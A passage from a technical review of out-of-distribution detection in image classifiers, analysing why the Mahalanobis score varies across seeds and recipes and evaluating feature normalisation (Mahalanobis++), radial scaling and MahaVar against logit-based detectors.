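$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\lVert p\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2\right) = -2\left(p\cdot\nabla_p L - q\cdot\nabla_q L\right) = 0$$

Training thus preserves the initial difference between the two squared sizes, except that weight decay on both groups shrinks it towards zero. Under the usual initialisation, this difference is similar for all channels because each feeds many random weights. A new seed is therefore unlikely to rescale a channel by a factor of 4 in this way alone. Large gradient steps and recipes that exempt some parameters from weight decay loosen this restriction.

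Networks trained with different seeds also learn different channels, not just rescaled copies of the same ones, which may be why channel strengths differ. RankFeat provably depends on something the classifier's output doesn't determine. It is plausible, but not proved, that differences in channel strength cause RankFeat's spread across seeds.

A score's invariance to linear maps of the features is a poor predictor of its stability between seeds. The Mahalanobis score varied a lot between seeds even though it is invariant under every invertible linear map. KNN was as stable as MSP in OpenOOD, although it depends on the scale of individual features.

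### The scarce-data explanation

Szyc and colleagues argue that retraining reproduces the classifier's decisions, but that feature-based detectors are unstable because they also model how the features of each class are distributed and have to fit that model to "scarce high-dimensional data". Their example is the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 features and 5,000 training images per class.

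How scarce the data are depends on whether the detector estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class or one tied matrix for all classes. For their Mahalanobis detector, Szyc and colleagues cite *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022), which calls the per-class version "Mah" and the tied version "MahUF". The 2023 results are labelled "Mah", so they probably come from separate matrices, each estimated from 5,000 images instead of the 50,000 that a tied matrix would use.

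The difference is large. If the features are Gaussian and a detector estimates a covariance matrix from $n$ images with $D$ features, a new image from the same class has an average squared distance of about

$$D\cdot\frac{n}{n-D}$$

while the training images themselves average $D$. With 2,048 features, new ID images average about 3,470 for $n = 5{,}000$, but only about 2,140 for $n = 50{,}000$. The first estimate makes ordinary test images look 70% farther away than training images, and the second makes them look 4% farther away.

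Maciejewski and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 2,000 features. With 5,000 training points, an OOD point needed an unsquared distance of more than 62 to stand out from new ID points, and with 20,000 a distance of 50 was enough. More training data also separated ID and OOD points better when the shift was moderate, but when it was large, the estimation error no longer mattered. Scarce data therefore harm detection, especially of near-OOD images.

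On real networks, though, pooling the classes didn't reliably help. The table gives the AUROC for one network per ID dataset:

| ID dataset and network | OOD set | Separate covariances | Tied covariance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | SVHN | 89.33% | 91.13% | 93.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 85.91% | 78.18% | 87.38% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | SVHN | 81.31% | 81.82% | 75.21% |
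| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 69.42% | 65.65% | 73.29% |

With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the tied covariance was almost 8 points worse than separate matrices, even though it was estimated from ten times as much data. The tied covariance did solve the estimation problem. On the ResNet, a standardised measure of the gap between training and test distances fell from 40.1 to 8.8, about the same as for Euclidean distance (8.9), which needs no covariance matrix. Estimating a shared covariance well evidently doesn't help if the classes have different covariances.

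Scarce data also doesn't explain why seeds differ, because every seed has the same number of features and training images. Under the Gaussian model, the invariance proof implies that estimation error affects the distances in the same way whatever the true covariance is. Scarce data could magnify a difference between two networks, but the difference has to come from the networks.

The OpenOOD results support this. The ResNet-18 networks there have 512 features, and the tied covariance uses 50,000 images, so the formula predicts an error of only about 1%. The Mahalanobis score was still unstable on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, while the relative score, which uses the same covariance estimate, was stable. The explanation also doesn't fit the BERT results, where MSP, which requires no density model, was the least stable detector. Szyc and colleagues leave a deeper analysis to future work.

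### Different losses on OOD data

Fang and colleagues study the loss as a function of the network's weights. Each training run ends in a separate low point of this function, called a "mode". In their plots for three seeds, the networks all lie in low-loss regions for ID data but in regions of clearly different loss for OOD data. They hypothesise that this is why detection results vary between seeds.

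The plots show that the three networks respond differently to OOD images, but it is less clear how this relates to the detectors. Computing a classification loss requires a correct class, which an OOD image doesn't have, so the value depends on the convention for choosing one. And if this loss, like the training loss, depends only on the class probabilities, it can't explain a case like the two-feature example, where the Mahalanobis decision flips while all probabilities stay the same.

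On ImageNet-1K, MSP was among the steadiest detectors in the same study, although it is computed directly from the probabilities and so might be expected to be affected most by the large differences in OOD loss. This could happen if the seeds mostly change which class an OOD image resembles and not how confident the network is. In that case, the OOD loss would be a poor predictor of how well a detector will do.

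The same paper uses t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions, to plot the features of 48 checkpoints from each of three training runs. The runs follow separate paths in the plot, though they would do so even if their features differed only by a rotation, which doesn't change the Mahalanobis score.

So far, the loss-landscape account mostly restates the observation that networks which agree on ID data disagree on OOD data. It would explain this variance if a network's OOD loss predicted the AUROC of particular detectors over many seeds.

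### Directions that classification hardly uses

In the example, retraining changed the features only along a direction that the classifier ignores. Real networks have many such directions. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, nine of the 512 directions were enough for classification, and they accounted for about 70% of the variance. The SVHN images varied more than in-distribution images even along directions where the training images hardly varied.

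Janiak and colleagues measured the contribution of each direction separately. For the eigenvector $v_i$ with variance $\lambda_i$, they define the separation as

$$S_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[\left(v_i^\top(h-\mu_k)\right)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\left(v_i^\top(h-\mu_k)\right)^2\right]\right)$$

where $k$ is the nearest class. A positive value means that the direction adds more to the distance of OOD images than to that of ID images. In the two-feature example, an ID image contributes 1 on average along each direction. If all OOD images resembled the one at (0.5, 0.5), the separation along the second direction would be 25 − 1 = 24 in the first run and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second. Along the first direction it would be −0.75 in both.

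In the ablation described earlier, the directions that mattered differed from model to model. Strong separation also did not guarantee good detection. A BEiTv2 vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K showed stronger separation along many directions than one fine-tuned on the larger ImageNet-21K, but its FPR95 was no better. $S_i$ compares only averages, whereas FPR95 also depends on how widely the distances of individual images vary.

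These measurements suggest why scores vary between seeds. Training barely constrains feature directions that classification hardly uses, so these directions may differ between runs, and the Mahalanobis score magnifies the differences by dividing by small variances. This is a conjecture, because neither study compared seeds. Müller and Hein link differences between models to another property, the strong variation in feature vector length, which the next section covers.

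The best indirect evidence for the conjecture is that the relative Mahalanobis score is stable across training runs in OpenOOD. This score largely cancels the directions along which the class means coincide, which reduced the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 near-OOD to about an eighth of that of the plain Mahalanobis score. A direct test would be to repeat the ablation by Janiak and colleagues on networks that differ only in their seed.

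### Neural collapse and the smallest eigenvalues

Long training can shrink the variances further. If a classifier keeps training after it has fitted all its training images, its features tend towards a simple geometric pattern called neural collapse. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, list four properties:

1. The features of each class converge to their class mean, so the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ tends to zero.
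2. The class means become equally distant from their common centre and from one another.
3. The weights of each class point in the same direction as its centred mean.
4. The classifier assigns each image to the nearest class mean.

Complete collapse is rare in practice, but networks move towards it well before training ends. Arranging the class means this way takes at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes, or 999 for ImageNet-1K. ResNet-50 has enough, with 2,048 features, but the vision transformer ViT-B has only 768.

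Collapse makes all the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ small, but its effect on detection also depends on how the features of OOD and held-out ID images move. Suppose that further training in the original two-feature example reduces both variances to a quarter, to 0.25 and 0.0025. If the OOD image stays at (0.5, 0.5), its distance to class A rises from 25.25 to 101, and it becomes easier to detect. If it also moves halfway towards the class mean, to (0.25, 0.25), its distance stays at 25.25. The loss doesn't determine which of these happens. If held-out ID images collapse less than the training images, their distances also grow, which can make detection harder.

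Eigenvalues near zero also make the score sensitive to small differences between training runs. If the variance along one direction is 0.0001 in one run and 0.0004 in another, the same deviation counts four times as much in the first. Both variances are tiny compared with the distances between class means, so the class probabilities hardly change. Differences in collapse may explain why the score varies across seeds, but this too is conjecture.

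Kim and Yoon provide evidence that OOD images differ from ID images in the part of the feature space that a collapsed classifier does not use. They measured the share of each image's squared feature length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. On average, this share was higher for ID images than for OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes. After full collapse, the class weights lie in that space, so the part of a feature vector outside it does not affect the differences between an image's logits. Kamoi and Kobayashi's result is also consistent with this, since ten class means span at most nine dimensions around their centre.

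If the variance along some direction reaches zero, for example because no training image activates a feature, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the distance depends on how the software handles this. Fortuna, a library for uncertainty estimation, uses the pseudoinverse, so a deviation of 0.01 along a zero-variance direction adds nothing to an OOD image's squared distance. In pytorch-ood, which replaces the zero variance with 0.000001, the same deviation adds 100.

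## How feature norms and training recipes affect the Mahalanobis score

Apart from its variation between seeds, the Mahalanobis score also differs widely between pretrained models. The comparisons here are between networks trained with different recipes, usually one per recipe.

The training recipe can greatly affect how well the Mahalanobis score detects OOD inputs. Müller and Hein tested two ViT-B/16 vision transformers that started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and differed only in the learning rates and augmentation used in their final training on ImageNet-1K. The first, "augreg" (for augmentation and regularisation), has an accuracy of 84.5% and a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 25.7%, averaged over five OOD sets. The second, "augreg2", is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its FPR95 is 54.2%. Müller and Hein trace such gaps to the norms (lengths) of the feature vectors.

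### Gaussian features would have similar norms

If the features of class $k$ followed the Gaussian model, their squared norm would have the mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\lVert h\rVert^2 = 2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2 + 4\,\mu_k^\top\Sigma\,\mu_k$$

With many features, the standard deviation of the squared norm is small compared with its mean. For example, with 1,024 features that each have a variance of 1 and a class mean of length 32, the squared norm averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78. The norm is therefore about 45 and typically varies by only 2%.

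Real features have unequal variances, so Müller and Hein simulated Gaussian features using the means and covariance fitted for the SwinV2-B transformer. The simulated feature norms hardly varied within a class. The actual norms varied far more, both within and between classes, and extreme values were common. Of four ViT-B/16 networks trained differently, only the augreg network had norms roughly like those expected under the Gaussian model.

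Quantile plots showed the same pattern. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means from the training features, divided the result by its standard deviation along one direction, and plotted its quantiles against those of a normal distribution. Gaussian data would lie on a diagonal line. For SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another transformer, the ends of the curve bent away from the line because large deviations were too frequent for a normal distribution. The augreg curve stayed close to the line.

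The third check concerns the tied covariance. Let $\Sigma_k$ be the covariance of class $k$ alone, and define

$$A_k = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_k-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^\top A_k u)^2\right] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_k^2)+(\operatorname{tr}A_k)^2}{D(D+2)}$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length one. After a rescaling that turns the tied covariance into the identity matrix, class $k$ has a variance of $1 + u^\top A_k u$ along $u$. The variance-deviation score, which is the average of this expression over all classes, is therefore a mean squared relative error. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so the variance of a class typically differs from the shared one by about 51%. For augreg it was 0.05, or about 22%. With some 1,280 Gaussian training images per class, sampling error would contribute only about 0.002, so even the augreg classes have different covariances.

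### Short feature vectors can pass as familiar

For SwinV2-B, an image's feature norm correlated strongly with its Mahalanobis distance, for both ID and OOD images. OOD images with small feature norms tended to get small distances, so the detector accepted them as ID. For augreg, feature norm and distance were uncorrelated.

Müller and Hein tested the effect directly by multiplying the SwinV2-B features of all NINCO images by a constant while leaving the ID features unchanged. Doubling the OOD features reduced FPR95 to zero. Halving them raised it to about 100%, and it stayed there for smaller factors, including zero, which gives every OOD image the same all-zero feature vector.

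In the example with 1,024 features, the detector accepts an all-zero vector because its squared distance to class $k$, $\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$, is 1,024, which is also the average squared distance of an ordinary ID image. The ID image has this distance because it deviates from its class mean a little in every direction. The zero vector lacks this ordinary variation, but its displacement from the class mean contributes the same squared distance.

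Small norms explain only some of the errors. Müller and Hein also found that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often have larger norms than ID images, which should make them easier to reject. The wide spread of norms among ID images probably matters too, because it gives some ID images very large distances. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images therefore also accepts more OOD images.

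### Mahalanobis++ divides each vector by its norm

The remedy, Mahalanobis++, replaces every feature vector with

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

and then proceeds as before. The class means and the tied covariance have to be computed again from the normalised training features, and each test image's features need the same normalisation. The network itself doesn't change.

A two-feature example shows why the second fit matters. Class A consists of equal numbers of images at (2, 0.2), (2, −0.2), (18, 1.8) and (18, −1.8). Its images all point in nearly the same direction but differ ninefold in length. Class B is the same with the two features swapped. The class means are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the tied covariance is diag(32.8, 32.8). An OOD image lies halfway between the two classes in direction:

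| Image | Squared distance, original features | Squared distance, normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| ID image at (2, 0.2) | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| ID image at (18, 1.8) | 2.05 | 2.0 |
| OOD image at (5, 5) | 1.52 | 118 |
| OOD image at (20, 20) | 15.2 | 118 |

With the original features, variation in length inflates the covariance so much that the shorter OOD image scores as more in-distribution than any ID image. Normalisation removes that variation and reduces the refitted variances to 0.005, which places both OOD images far outside the two classes.

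Normalisation also removes feature length, which can help detect outliers. The plain score would reject an image with the feature vector (200, 20), which is eleven times as long as any in the training set. After normalisation, the image's distance is 2.0, because its vector points in the same direction as those of some images of class A.

### Results on 44 ImageNet models

Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers on NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and from 53.8% to 42.9% on NINCO alone. It helped 41 of the 44 models, and the median improvement was about 6 points. The largest improvement, from 95.5% to 44.5%, was for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which compares images with one another during training.

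For SwinV2-B, FPR95 on NINCO fell to 31.3%, which closes the gap to augreg described in the first section.

The next table gives average FPR95 over the five OOD sets, along with the variance-deviation score, for eight networks with additional pretraining data.

| Network | FPR95, original | FPR95, normalised | Deviation, original | Deviation, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
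| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| EVA02-B | 25.5% | 21.0% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 43.2% | 28.1% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 54.2% | 38.2% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 47.1% | 30.4% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Normalisation made the class covariances more alike in every network except augreg. But the deviation score doesn't predict which networks detect OOD images well, so a poor Gaussian fit is not enough to explain poor detection. By this measure, ConvNeXtV2-B and EVA02-B violate the shared-covariance assumption about four times as strongly as augreg, yet their original FPR95 is about the same as augreg's. Augreg2 violates the assumption less than ConvNeXtV2-B and EVA02-B do, but its FPR95 is twice theirs.

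Müller and Hein also found that the ID images SwinV2-B wrongly rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with the original features and from 728 with the normalised ones. If every validation image had the same 5% chance of rejection, the rejected images would come from about 920 classes. Normalisation thus removes some, but not most, of the bias against certain classes.

Normalisation helped the relative Mahalanobis score less, lowering its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%. The relative score was slightly better than the plain score before normalisation and clearly worse afterwards, except on NINCO, where the two were nearly equal (43.2% and 42.9%).

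The normalised score also did better on smaller images. Average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1% across eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, and from 69.5% to 46.2% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

### Networks that normalisation does not help

The three ImageNet models that got worse with normalisation are augreg, its larger version ViT-L/16 (from 21.0% to 23.9%) and a ResNet-50 (from 49.5% to 52.0%). The two transformers already had well-behaved norms, so normalisation had little to correct, but it still discarded the norm, which may have carried useful information.

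Müller and Hein don't know why augreg training produces such features. The recipe alone doesn't guarantee them, since two smaller transformers trained with augreg gained 5.0 and 7.5 points from normalisation.

Normalisation reduced the FPR95 gap between augreg and augreg2 from 28.5 points to 9.9. Most of the difference between these two fine-tuning recipes therefore seems to involve feature norms. Some of the difference could also be due to the seed, since there was only one network for each recipe.

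### Tests with synthetic images

The Mahalanobis score often accepts pictures of a single colour or of random noise, which should be easy to reject. Müller and Hein tested it on 17 kinds of synthetic image and counted a test as failed if FPR95 was 10% or more. SwinV2-B failed 10 of the 17 tests with its original features and none with normalised ones. The CLIP transformer, pretrained on images with captions, went from 14 failures to none.

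Such images contain little variation, so they produce weak activations and short feature vectors. This is the case that the norm explanation fits best.

Normalisation didn't solve the problem for every network. Of the 39 models in the full list, 4 passed all the tests with original features and 19 with normalised ones. The convolutional network ConvNeXt-B still failed 15 tests, compared with 16 before. Pretraining seems to matter. Of the 19 models that passed with normalised features, 17 had been trained on a larger dataset than ImageNet-1K, while 16 of the other 20 had been trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

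### Predicting detection from ID geometry

Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the ID features that predicts how well the Mahalanobis score will work on a given network. Their predictor is the product of two numbers, and it needs no OOD images.

The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions the features vary in around a typical image. In a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours, and in a solid block it multiplies the number by eight. For an image whose $j$-th nearest neighbour lies at distance $r_j$, the estimate is

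$$m = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_j}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

Janiak and colleagues use $n = 50$ neighbours and average over images.

The second number describes how quickly the within-class variances decline. It comes from fitting the line $\log\lambda_i \approx a + s\,i$ to the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope $s$ means that a few directions hold most of the within-class variance. Across the pretrained models, those with a lower $m|s|$ tended to have a lower FPR95.

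Janiak and colleagues' explanation for this pattern is less convincing. They propose a trade-off in which good detection requires tight classes if the features vary in only a few directions locally, and they associate tight classes with a steep slope. A low $m$ with a shallow slope should then be bad for detection, but that combination gives the lowest product, which is supposed to indicate the best detection.

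The product also can't determine the Mahalanobis score by itself. As shown earlier, an invertible linear map of the features leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged. One such map makes all eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ equal, which sets the slope, and therefore the product, to zero without affecting detection. The correlation must come from regularities in how these networks were trained, so it may not carry over to networks trained with very different recipes.

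### Radial scaling and the choice of β

Janiak and colleagues also generalised normalisation. Instead of dividing by the full norm, they divide by a power of it:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Dividing a feature vector $h$ by $\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}$ keeps its direction and changes its norm to $\lVert h\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ the features don't change, and with $\beta = 1$ all norms become one, as in Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce the ratio between norms. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ changes norms of 4 and 16 to 2 and 4, so the ratio drops from 4 to 2. A negative $\beta$ increases the ratio, and a $\beta$ above 1 makes the longer vector the shorter one.

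The method chooses $\beta$ for each network from ID images alone:

1. Transform the features with a range of values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2.
2. For each value, compute $m|s|$ on held-out ImageNet-1K training images.
3. Average the product at the two ends of the range.
4. Choose the value of $\beta$ inside the range whose product differs most from that average.

If the curve has no clear turning point, the method takes the $\beta$ with the highest product.

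In most networks the curve rises and then falls, so step 4 picks the highest product. Across networks, however, a low product was associated with better detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between networks need not hold when $\beta$ varies within one network. The predictor's success across models therefore doesn't justify the selection rule, which needs support from its own results.

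Over 12 transformers and the same five OOD sets, the selected $\beta$ reduced the average FPR95 modestly, from 37.2% with the original features to 35.3%, compared with 36.0% at unit length. For the relative score, the average was 37.2% with the original features, 36.1% at unit length and 35.8% with the selected $\beta$. For the plain score, the selected $\beta$ beat both the original features and unit length on 7 of the 12 networks, by at most 1.4 points. On one EVA02 network it was 1.3 points worse than unit length.

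Selecting $\beta$ has the clearest advantage on networks where normalisation makes detection worse. For a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K, normalising features to unit length raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the selected $\beta$ kept it at 25.3%.

No single value of $\beta$ suits every model, because the feature norms carry different information in each. Removing the norms helps when they mostly reflect the class or brightness of an image, but keeping or even enlarging their differences can be better when they separate ID from OOD images. The best $\beta$ in the experiments ranged from negative values to values above 1 and differed between OOD sets as well as between models. Any rule that chooses $\beta$ from ID images alone must therefore compromise between the kinds of OOD images that might appear.

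### MahaVar adds the variance across classes

The Mahalanobis score keeps only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon noticed that the other distances also contain information. An ID image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an OOD image tends to have more similar distances to all of them. Their detector, MahaVar, subtracts a multiple of the variance of the distances across classes:

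$$\text{score}(h) = \min_k d_k(\hat h) - \alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_k\!\left[d_k(\hat h)\right]$$

It uses normalised features, and a high score again means an unusual image.

Suppose there are five classes. An ID image has squared distances of 4, 12, 12, 12 and 12, and an OOD image has 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The Mahalanobis score is 4 for both. The variances are 10.24 and 0.64, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the MahaVar scores are 2.98 and 3.94, and the OOD image now ranks as more unusual.

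Kim and Yoon explain the difference using neural collapse, the geometric pattern described in the previous section. If the class means all have length $R$ and are equally spaced around the origin, the variance of the squared Euclidean distances from a vector of length one is exactly

$$\operatorname{Var}_k\lVert\hat h-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \frac{4R^2\rho}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. The variance term therefore rewards images whose features lie mostly in that space. It says nothing about how far they are from the nearest class, which may be why the variance was a poor detector by itself, with an average FPR95 of 88.9%.

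The main test used a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B, all trained on ImageNet-1K. Averaged over the three networks and five OOD sets, FPR95 was 62.9% for the plain score, 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 44.7% for MahaVar. Adding the variance term without normalisation gave 52.3%, so either normalisation or the variance term alone can provide most of MahaVar's improvement over the plain score.

Neither change helped on ViT-B, where the three figures were 48.4%, 48.9% and 48.5%. Kim and Yoon attribute MahaVar's small gain there to the network having too few features for 1,000 equally spaced class means. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar improved the average FPR95 from 49.6% with Mahalanobis++ to 45.6%, but with SVHN as the OOD set, FPR95 worsened from 60.2% to 83.9%.

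MahaVar also needs OOD images to set $\alpha$, unlike Mahalanobis++ and radial scaling. For the ImageNet networks, Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ using validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets. On these validation images, the AUROC for ResNet-50 rose from 92.3% without the variance term to 92.8% with $\alpha = 0.05$, but fell to 89.3% with $\alpha = 0.2$. A variant that uses a ratio and has no $\alpha$ did slightly better than MahaVar on ResNet-50.

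Their version of Mahalanobis++ also differs slightly from the usual one by adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. Feature vectors of length one have a total variance of at most 1, so the 2,048 feature variances of a ResNet-50 average less than 0.0005. The added constant is larger than that average and moves the score towards Euclidean distance. Consistent with this, plain Euclidean distance on normalised features had an average FPR95 of 49.3%, only 1.9 points worse than their Mahalanobis++.

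### Spread between models and spread between seeds

Normalisation makes the Mahalanobis score somewhat more consistent between models. Across the 44 ImageNet models, the standard deviation of FPR95 fell from 13.5 points to 9.9. Much of that drop comes from the ResNet-50 trained with the contrastive loss. Without that model, the standard deviation fell only from about 11 points to 10.

It is unknown whether any of these fixes reduces the spread between seeds. Müller and Hein, Janiak and colleagues, and Kim and Yoon do not report how much their results vary when the same recipe is trained again. The "instability" that Janiak and colleagues analyse is the variation of the score between ID images within one network.

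Normalisation could plausibly help if retraining mainly changes the norms of the feature vectors. Dividing a vector by its norm scales all its features by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Normalisation would therefore help less if retraining changes the spread along particular directions, as in the earlier example where one feature's variance rose from 0.01 to 0.25.

Normalising the features could even add variation, because the normalised score, unlike the plain score, generally changes under an invertible linear map of the features. Such a map can lengthen some feature vectors more than others. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are certain to leave the normalised score unchanged.

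A first test of whether normalisation makes detection steadier across training runs would need no new training, because Kim and Yoon took their CIFAR networks from OpenOOD, which has three training runs per dataset. Computing the plain and normalised scores on all three would give a rough comparison of how much each score's AUROC varies between runs. A smaller spread would not be enough to show that detection is steadier, because normalisation also raises the average AUROC, which narrows the spread by itself.

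## Comparison with logit-based detectors on ImageNet

Two large comparisons on ImageNet-1K rank the Mahalanobis score very differently. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran it on one ResNet-50, where it did far worse than MSP, MaxLogit and energy. Müller and Hein ran it on 44 networks, where it did better than all three on average. RankFeat appears only in the first comparison, where its results were close to chance.

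| Detector | OpenOOD, near AUROC | OpenOOD, far AUROC | 44 networks, FPR95 | 44 networks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% | 52.7% | 85.0% |
| MaxLogit | 76.46% | 89.57% | 49.0% | 84.4% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% | 53.0% | 81.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44% | 74.25% | 42.5% | 89.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99% | 86.38% | 41.8% | 89.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | – | – | 34.9% | 91.2% |
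| KNN | 71.10% | 90.18% | 48.9% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% | 41.9% | 89.1% |
| RankFeat | 50.99% | 53.93% | – | – |

The first study reports AUROC and the second mainly FPR95, but the metric doesn't explain the conflict, because the Mahalanobis score also beats MSP by 4 points in AUROC on the 44 networks. Both studies use the same five OOD sets, so the main remaining difference is the networks.

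The activation-shaping method ASH shows the same kind of reversal. It had the highest AUROC of all post-hoc detectors on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 (78.17% near-OOD, 95.74% far-OOD), but the worst average FPR95 on the 44 networks, at 90.7%.

### Three ResNet-50 networks

Comparing three ResNet-50 networks helps narrow down the cause because they share an architecture. OpenOOD uses one from the torchvision library with an accuracy of 76.2%. Müller and Hein tested a newer torchvision network, which was trained with a different recipe and reaches 80.9%, and the network trained with a contrastive loss, which reaches 78.7%. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five OOD sets. The OpenOOD average weights the near result by two and the far result by three, to match the number of sets in each group.

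| Detector | OpenOOD's network | Newer recipe | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.5% | 77.5% | 85.2% |
| MaxLogit | 84.3% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| Energy | 84.0% | 52.6% | 87.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.7% | 86.5% | 52.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | – | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.6% | 84.6% | 76.5% |
| KNN | 82.5% | 79.7% | 86.4% |
| ViM | 84.4% | 82.0% | 82.3% |

The Mahalanobis AUROC is 20 points higher on the newer network than on OpenOOD's, while the energy AUROC is 31 points lower, almost at chance. The ranking therefore changed at least as much because the logits got worse as because the distances got better. On the newer network, FPR95 is 49.5% for Mahalanobis, 72.0% for MSP and 95.9% for energy. Szyc and colleagues saw the energy score collapse similarly when they added MixUp to the training recipe.

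The seed is unlikely to have caused this reversal. Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152 from the newer torchvision series, and both show the same pattern, with an FPR95 of about 45% for Mahalanobis, 67% for MSP and 82% for energy. By contrast, MSP beat Mahalanobis on all three ResNet-18 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-200, with a near-OOD AUROC of 83.3 ± 0.1% against 61.9 ± 0.5%. The two groups of networks also differ in size and number of classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training recipe, but it suggests that the recipe is the cause.

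On the contrastive network, energy's FPR95 of 47.3% was far better than the plain Mahalanobis score's 95.5%, but slightly worse than the 44.5% that the Mahalanobis score reached with normalised features. The features evidently contained the information needed for detection, but the Mahalanobis score did not capture it without normalisation.

The gap between Mahalanobis and MaxLogit also depends on the pretraining data. On the 18 of the 44 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, the average FPR95 is 50.9% for Mahalanobis and 61.7% for MaxLogit. On the 26 networks with additional pretraining data, the averages are closer, at 36.6% and 40.2%. The plain Mahalanobis score beats all three of MSP, MaxLogit and energy on 16 of the 18 networks, but on only 15 of the 26. Mahalanobis++ beats all three on all 44 networks.

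GEN, a newer logit-based score computed from the softmax probabilities, is stronger than those three. Its average FPR95 is 43.6%, about one percentage point worse than plain Mahalanobis, and it beats plain Mahalanobis on 20 of the 44 networks. It beats Mahalanobis++, the normalised version, on only one. The evidence that distance-based scores outperform logit-based ones on ImageNet therefore comes mainly from Mahalanobis++.

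A second study, by Janiak and colleagues, found similar results for transformers. Across its 12 networks, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for plain Mahalanobis, 52.7% for MSP and 53.0% for MaxLogit, and Mahalanobis beat the other two on every network. Both studies used checkpoints from the same public library, so their results are not fully independent.

### Why RankFeat was close to chance

Song and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 92.15% for fused RankFeat, about 40 points above its OpenOOD results. Differences in the test sets, the network and the block that RankFeat alters could each contribute to the gap.

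Different test sets can't alone explain why RankFeat's average AUROC is lower in OpenOOD. The original average of 92.15% covers iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. RankFeat can score at most 100% on each of SUN and Places, so its original AUROCs on iNaturalist and Textures must add up to at least 4 × 92.15 − 200 = 168.6. OpenOOD's far group contains those two sets and OpenImage-O, and RankFeat's AUROCs on all three add up to only 161.8. RankFeat must therefore have done worse on iNaturalist and Textures combined in OpenOOD.

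The choice of block is also a weak explanation, because RankFeat's results on the original network were far from chance with every block.

The network is the most likely cause. The original experiment used a ResNetv2-101. RankFeat did worse than the energy score on all five of Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks. On Zhang and colleagues' three ImageNet-200 networks, its far-OOD AUROC was 38.2 ± 3.9%, which is worse than guessing.

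A structural difference between ResNet-50 and ResNetv2 may matter when RankFeat alters Block 4. ResNet-50 pools its last feature map directly after a ReLU, so the map has no negative entries, and the map's strongest component can account for most of its average. If that component is spread almost evenly over the positions, the position patterns of all the other components average almost zero, because they are perpendicular to it. Pooling then leaves almost nothing of them, as in the earlier example where both rows of the altered matrix averaged zero. In ResNetv2, normalisation and a ReLU come between the altered map and the pooling step, so positive and negative values no longer cancel in the same way. This explanation is a conjecture and doesn't cover alterations of Block 3.

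### Relative Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM

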